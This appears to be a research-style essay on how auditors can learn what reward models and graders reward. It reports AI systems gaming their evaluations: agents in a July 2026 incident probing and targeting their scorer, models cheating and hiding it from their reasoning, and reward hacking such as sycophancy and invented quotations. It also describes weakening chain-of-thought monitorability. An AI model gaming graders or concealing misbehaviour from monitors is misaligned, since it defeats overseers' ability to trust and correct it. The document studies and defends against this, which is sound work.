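There is a good argument for paying attention to a model's reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that reinforcement learning usually rewards the final answer and shapes the reasoning only indirectly, so the reasoning may contain things that training discourages in the answer, such as an intention to misbehave. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that reading a model's reasoning can catch misbehaviour far more effectively than looking only at its actions and answers.

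But catching misbehaviour is different from learning what a grader rewards. A model that writes "the grader likes compliments" is stating a folk model, which could have come from its own training, from research papers about other companies' reward models, or from a hint in the prompt. Suppose the model would write this 90% of the time if its reward model rewarded compliments, but also 60% of the time if it didn't, because it has read that human raters enjoy flattery. An auditor who thought the claim 20% likely should raise her estimate only to 27%.

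An incident in July 2026 illustrates how little a model may know about its grader. During a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Three investigators worked at OpenAI for a total of six days, according to the start of the report, which beSpacific reproduces in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). One of them, Greenblatt (2026), writes under the same title that the agents coordinated multi-day efforts aimed at the program scoring them. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR concluded that the agents wanted to understand how this program worked.

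The agents spent days investigating the scorer, which they would have had no reason to do if they already understood it. What they wrote about it is therefore best read as guesses, some of which they may have tested. These guesses were also about the scorer for one test, so they are not evidence about the reward models used to train the agents, which could reward quite different things.

Also, 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed. An auditor who wants to use written reasoning as evidence must first establish that it is genuine.

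A model's silence about its grader is harder to interpret than a statement about it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models for cheating, which it defines as pursuing a goal in unintended or unauthorised ways, and every model it tested tried to cheat. The models did not reliably admit this when asked, and they often did not mention it in their written reasoning. A model can therefore exploit a grader's weakness without writing anything about the grader that an auditor could read.

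This kind of evidence is likely to become scarcer. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better base models were better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, and that reinforcement learning could increase models' control over what their written reasoning contains. The researchers call these abilities imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but expect monitoring through written reasoning to get harder as models become more capable. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several properties that make monitoring possible were weakening. The technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that some were weakening faster than the institute had expected.

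A model's reasoning about its grader is still worth reading because it can suggest a possibility nobody had thought to check. An auditor comparing thousands of habits before and after training might never think of compliments, but a single sentence in a chain of thought could point her to them. If she had access to the reward model, she could test the idea without having to decide whether to believe the sentence, by comparing the scores for the same soup recipe with and without "Great question!"

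## Testing guesses about a reward model directly

Developers who have access to a reward model can directly test each belief about what it rewards, instead of inferring this from a chatbot's habits. To test an opening compliment such as "Great question!", an auditor would compare the model's scores for pairs of answers that are identical except for the compliment. The auditor would need several hundred pairs, because a compliment may suit some questions better than others.

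A higher score would show that the reward model favours compliments, but it wouldn't show that this is a mistake, because people might like compliments too. So the auditor also needs an independent judgement of quality. When ETS invited people to fool e-rater, human readers provided that judgement.

### An automatic search for biases

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, built a search that makes both comparisons. It works with *attributes*, which are features of an answer that one can describe in words, such as ending with "Hope this helps!" A reward model's *bias strength* for an attribute *A* is

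*R*(*A*) = average of [*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₀)]

where *x* is a prompt, and *y*₁ and *y*₀ are versions of the same answer with and without the attribute. The attribute counts as a bias if *R*(*A*) is above zero but a judge chooses the version with the attribute less than half the time. Human judges would have been expensive, so the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5. A bias in this sense is a disagreement between two AI models, one of which the researchers trust more.

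The search covers one topic at a time, such as how-to questions or conspiracy theories:

1. Six language models of various sizes answer prompts on the topic, and the reward model scores their answers.
2. Another language model reads several answers to the same prompt, sorted by score, and suggests attributes that might explain the order. The researchers don't mention reward models, so that it won't just list biases it has read about. They also reverse the scores and ask what the low-scoring answers have in common, which steers it towards faults.
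3. The search merges similar suggestions and keeps 64.
4. A "rewriter" model adds each attribute to existing answers and changes as little else as possible. The reward model and Claude then compare the two versions.
5. The search keeps the suggestions that best combine a higher reward with a lower opinion from Claude. A language model writes four variations on each, and these go back to step 4.

After five rounds, the search has tested about 320 suggestions on each topic, and some will have done well by luck. So the researchers tested the remaining candidates on new prompts, with rewriters from three different companies in case one rewriter had introduced some other change. They also required stronger statistical evidence when there were more candidates, and removed duplicates and anything people wouldn't mind. This left 17 candidates from seven of the 20 topics. On a third set of prompts,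 ten of the 17 passed a stricter test for both the reward model and Claude.

### Bold text, triple spaces and invented quotations

Wang and colleagues studied Skywork-V2-8B, which then led RewardBench 2, a ranking of reward models. They first checked whether paired tests gave sensible results for known biases. The reward model in an earlier study, *From Lists to Emojis*, had strongly favoured bold text and disfavoured emojis and exclamation marks. On a broad mix of prompts, Skywork-V2-8B also favoured bold text, but none of the other six kinds of formatting they tried. On how-to questions it strongly favoured lists too, so someone who believed that it rewards lists would be right about those questions but wrong about most others.

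The strangest new finding was that the reward model often gave a higher score to an answer with three spaces between words. The search came across this in questions about politics, by an odd route:

| Round | Suggested attribute | Average change in reward | How often Claude chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0% |
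| 2 | Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| 3 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

A typo in one of the sampled answers prompted the first suggestion, that typos would raise the score. Typos lowered it, and the next suggestion was also wrong. Both probably survived because Claude disliked them so much, and the search keeps some candidates that do very well on only one of its two measures. Triple spacing raised the score on more than half of the conversational topics, but not all.

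A more worrying bias appeared in questions about events that had never happened. For example, one prompt asked whether an update to a video game had secretly switched on a feature. In the original answer, the model said it couldn't verify this. The rewritten answer added an invented quotation from the game's maker, "No crossplay changes." The search had produced only the hypothesis that the reward model favours short quotations from named officials. The researchers suspected a broader bias, so they wrote their own attribute, which called for specific false details that were not obviously wrong. Adding such details raised the reward by 2.52 points on average, but Claude chose the version with them only 16% of the time.

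Wang and colleagues speculate that reward models like this one may partly explain why chatbots become more convincing without becoming more accurate, but they did not train a chatbot to test this. They also point out that a chatbot may never learn some of these biases, because it would hardly ever write answers that trigger them. This is much more likely to be true of triple spaces than of invented details, which chatbots produce without encouragement.

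Some of the rewrites also changed more than one thing. One answer to a conspiracy theorist was "I can't help with that." The rewriter added a sentence suggesting a mental health professional, which took the answer from five words to 18. A higher score might reflect the advice or only that the answer was no longer a bare refusal.

### Whether refining the guesses helps

Wang and colleagues tested whether repeated rounds improved the search by comparing three versions, each with 320 suggestions. One refined its suggestions over five rounds, another refined them over three, and the third tested them all at once. Five rounds gave the best results and a single round the worst. But this is fairly weak evidence, because the researchers ran each version only once and only six topics produced any biases that passed the filters.

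They also checked whether the search would miss a known bias. They altered a reward model to give a bonus for one of three features, such as opening with "Sure" or "Certainly", and added random noise to its scores. The language model suggested the right feature even when the noise nearly hid the bonus, so it can't have relied on the scores alone. It seems to have drawn on prior assumptions about what a reward model might favour, much as many participants in the feed-ranking experiment assumed that engagement counted. Such assumptions do less harm here because a paired test follows every suggestion.

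The language model did worse when nearly all or hardly any of the sampled answers had the feature. It can't detect a feature that is in none of the answers, so sea shanties would be unlikely to come up in the first round unless one of the six models had written one.

### Five biases in five reward models

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) worked from a list of suspected biases instead of searching for new ones. They tested five reward models: Skywork-V2-8B, three other recent models, and the older DeBERTa. Most of their questions had a known right answer, so they did not need a judge.

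| Suspected bias | Found in reward models before? | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Yes | Make a correct answer much longer | DeBERTa favoured long answers; several newer models penalised them |
| Overconfidence | Yes | Add "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the correct answer | Accuracy fell by 22.6% on average |
| Sycophancy | Yes | Have the user suggest a wrong answer | The wrong answer won in 24% to 63% of cases |
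| Answer order | No | Move the correct option | Results varied by 2% to 28% between positions |
| Model-specific style | No | Compare scores with how typical each answer is of a given language model | Average correlations of 0.08 to 0.12 |

The length result contradicts the very common belief that reward models prefer longer answers. Fein and colleagues gave each reward model a wrong and a correct answer to a school maths problem, both usually under 200 words. They then replaced the correct answer with a version of about 480 words. DeBERTa chose the correct answer more often after the change, but several newer models chose the short wrong one more often. The newer models' developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length and had apparently overcorrected.

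An observer without paired tests could easily have missed this. Skywork-V2-8B is one of the models that penalised long answers in the maths test. Across the varied answers in RewardBench 2, however, its scores had a correlation of +0.27 with length, possibly because the longer answers there were better.

To test for sycophancy, the researchers used only questions that the reward model had got right when the user suggested no answer. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the best of the five models still scored it highest 24% of the time, and DeBERTa did so 63% of the time. DeBERTa's figure may not be pure sycophancy, because its scores seem to change whenever the prompt does. When the user suggested the *right* answer, DeBERTa scored it highest only 60% of the time, although it had done so every time without the suggestion.

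The style result is the least certain of the five. Fein and colleagues measured how much more probable each answer was under one language model than under nine others, and compared this with the answer's reward. Correlations for individual language models reached 0.2 to 0.4 in either direction, which would account for 4% to 16% of the variation in how answers ranked. But the test was not paired, and answers in the style of a good model may be better answers.

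The researchers also tried a simple repair. A reward model turns each answer into a long list of internal numbers, its *activations*, before it computes a score. The researchers found the direction in which the activations shift when an answer becomes, say, more hesitant, and removed the part of the activations that lies along it. This reduced the biases for length, overconfidence and answer order, and accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3% with all three repairs in place. The repair did not work for sycophancy, because models that agreed less with users who were wrong also agreed less with users who were right.

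### A Hacker and an Auditor

An auditor could also train a second model to exploit the reward model and study the exploits it finds. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained two models against each other. The Hacker is a language model that learns to write answers with high scores. The Auditor is a classifier that learns to tell the Hacker's exploits from good answers, and the Hacker's score is reduced when the Auditor flags an answer as an exploit.

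The Auditor uses the reward model's activations, which can differ even when two answers get the same score. To test it, the researchers collected 500 good answers and 500 exploits, all with high scores. The reward model's average score was 0.91 for the good answers and 0.89 for the exploits. The Auditor's average probability that an answer was genuine was 0.89 for the good answers and 0.21 for the exploits. GPT-4, which was given only the text, separated the groups better than the reward model but less well than the Auditor, with averages of 0.78 and 0.34.

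The researchers then trained new chatbots with the reward multiplied by a power of the Auditor's probability, usually its square. Squaring would leave a typical good answer with 79% of its reward (0.89²) and a typical exploit with 4% (0.21²). The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B, one of their three base models.

| | Before training | Ordinary training | Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | Training with the Auditor |
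|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic answers | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Average length (tokens) | 142 | 341 | 184 | 157 |
| Cheating on coding tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% | 18.4% |

Training with the Auditor barely reduced helpfulness, which was 78.6 compared with 79.2 after ordinary training. The Hacker's answers were useful by themselves, since retraining the reward model on them removed much of the problem.

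It is less clear how accurate the Auditor is. Beigi and colleagues report that it misjudged 4% to 7% of good answers and 5% to 9% of exploits. Those error rates imply that it would rate a random good answer above a random exploit at least 85% of the time, but when they measured this directly, the average was 82%. The two results must therefore come from different sets of answers, and the Auditor's accuracy evidently depends on the set. An Auditor trained on sycophancy also did fairly well on length, and vice versa (75% to 77%). When either the training or the test involved cheating on code, the figure was only 55% to 62%, compared with 50% for guessing. An Auditor might therefore miss a kind of exploit that its Hacker never tried.

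The method also requires access to the activations of a reward model that doesn't change during training, and it can't correct the human raters' mistakes. Its main drawback for an audit is that the Auditor produces a number rather than an explanation. A developer who wanted to know what the reward model favours would still have to read the Hacker's answers, form a theory and test it.

### What voters favour on Chatbot Arena

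AI developers are strategic users of Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks chatbots by public vote. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. A high rank is good publicity, but developers can't see why voters choose as they do. The votes are much like the comparisons that reward models are trained on.

The site gives each model a strength, and the log-odds that model A beats model B are the difference between their strengths, *a* − *b*. In 2024 the group behind the site added the style of the answers to this calculation, as LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains. The log-odds become

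*a* − *b* + *γz*

where *z* is the difference in some feature of style and *γ* is how much it sways voters. For length, *z* depends on the difference divided by the total. An answer of 40 tokens is therefore much longer than one of 20 (20/60 = 0.33), while 520 is hardly longer than 500 (20/1,020 = 0.02).

LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* repeated the analysis in April 2025 and added emojis and tone.

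| Feature | Estimate in 2024 | Estimate in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.238 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.020 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.029 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.014 |
| Emojis | – | −0.004 |
| Very positive tone | – | 0.029 |

If one unit is a standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one unit longer than its rival would win 56% of votes between equally strong models. An answer with one unit more bold text would win just over 50%.

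Formatting looks more important if one ignores length. When LMSYS left length out, the estimate for lists was 0.111 instead of 0.031, because answers with lists also tend to be long. A developer who noticed that models with many lists did well would probably have overrated lists. Similarly, in Arena's newer version of the 2025 analysis, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but the estimated effect of tone is much smaller once the regression controls for length and the strength of each model.

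When LMSYS adjusted its rankings for style in 2024, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th place to 18th and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. LMSYS warned that the analysis is observational. For example, an answer that explains its reasoning is both longer and more likely to be right, and voters may care only about whether it is right. The group hoped to run randomised trials.

### Llama 4

When Meta announced its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena for an "experimental chat version" of one of them, Maverick (quoted in Willison, 2025). This version ranked second, but it was not the model Meta had released. LMArena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that this version was customised for human preference, and published more than 2,000 of this version's contests (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025).

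The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the experimental model's answers as consistently longer and more formatted, with frequent emojis. If these habits reflect what Meta believed about voters, Meta was right about length, roughly right that formatting helps a little, and probably wrong about emojis. The model fell to fifth place once the site controlled for style. The standard version of Maverick later ranked 32nd, though The Decoder notes that score differences between models were often marginal. Length and formatting therefore seem to explain only part of the experimental version's success.

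But Meta may not have had any theory about emojis. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta tested 27 private versions on the site in a single month before the launch. A company that can test that many versions can pick the winner without knowing why it won. The emojis may have come along with something voters did like, just as the extra rhymes came along with the rewarded errors in the model with planted beliefs.

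Picking the best of 27 also inflates the score. If all 27 were equally good and each measured score were typically off by 10 points, the highest would be about 20 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues also found that training a model on a mixture with 70% Arena data raised its win rate on a test resembling the site to 49.9%, from 23.5% without such data. Several of them work for Cohere, which competes with Meta, but Yann LeCun has since conceded part of the criticism. LeCun, who was then leaving his job as Meta's chief AI scientist, said the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks (The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*).

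### Guesses that a search would miss

People who read the published contests soon formed their own theories about what wins votes. One recipe, reproduced in the newsletter thezvi, begins with praising the user, because nearly every answer from the experimental Maverick seemed to open with something like "That's a very insightful question!" LMArena's regression has a term for overall tone but none for an opening compliment, so the site's researchers had not tested this hypothesis.

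The recipe is poor evidence that compliments win votes. Its author was looking at a model whose answers were also unusually long, so voters may have liked the length and put up with the flattery. A reward model could test the belief in minutes by scoring several hundred answers with and without a compliment. Testing real voters would take longer, since the site would have to show each version to a different group of them.

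Beliefs like this are most useful for finding features that an automatic search would miss. People with something to gain try strange things. Wang's search starts from ordinary answers by ordinary models, so it might never have found the most successful trick against e-rater in 2001, which was pasting in the same paragraph several times.

Users' beliefs also save work. An auditor who tests 1,000 features needs 50 times as many tests as one who starts with 20 beliefs. Each test also needs about 1.7 times as many pairs of answers, because with more tests she needs stronger evidence to avoid being misled by chance. Wang and colleagues limited their study to one family of reward models because of the cost of the judge, so a good list of suspicions could have let them cover more.

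But even a shared, well-supported belief among researchers can be out of date. Anyone who had read about reward models would have expected them to favour long answers. A developer who acted on this without a paired test might have added a length penalty to a reward model that already gave correct answers lower scores for being too long.
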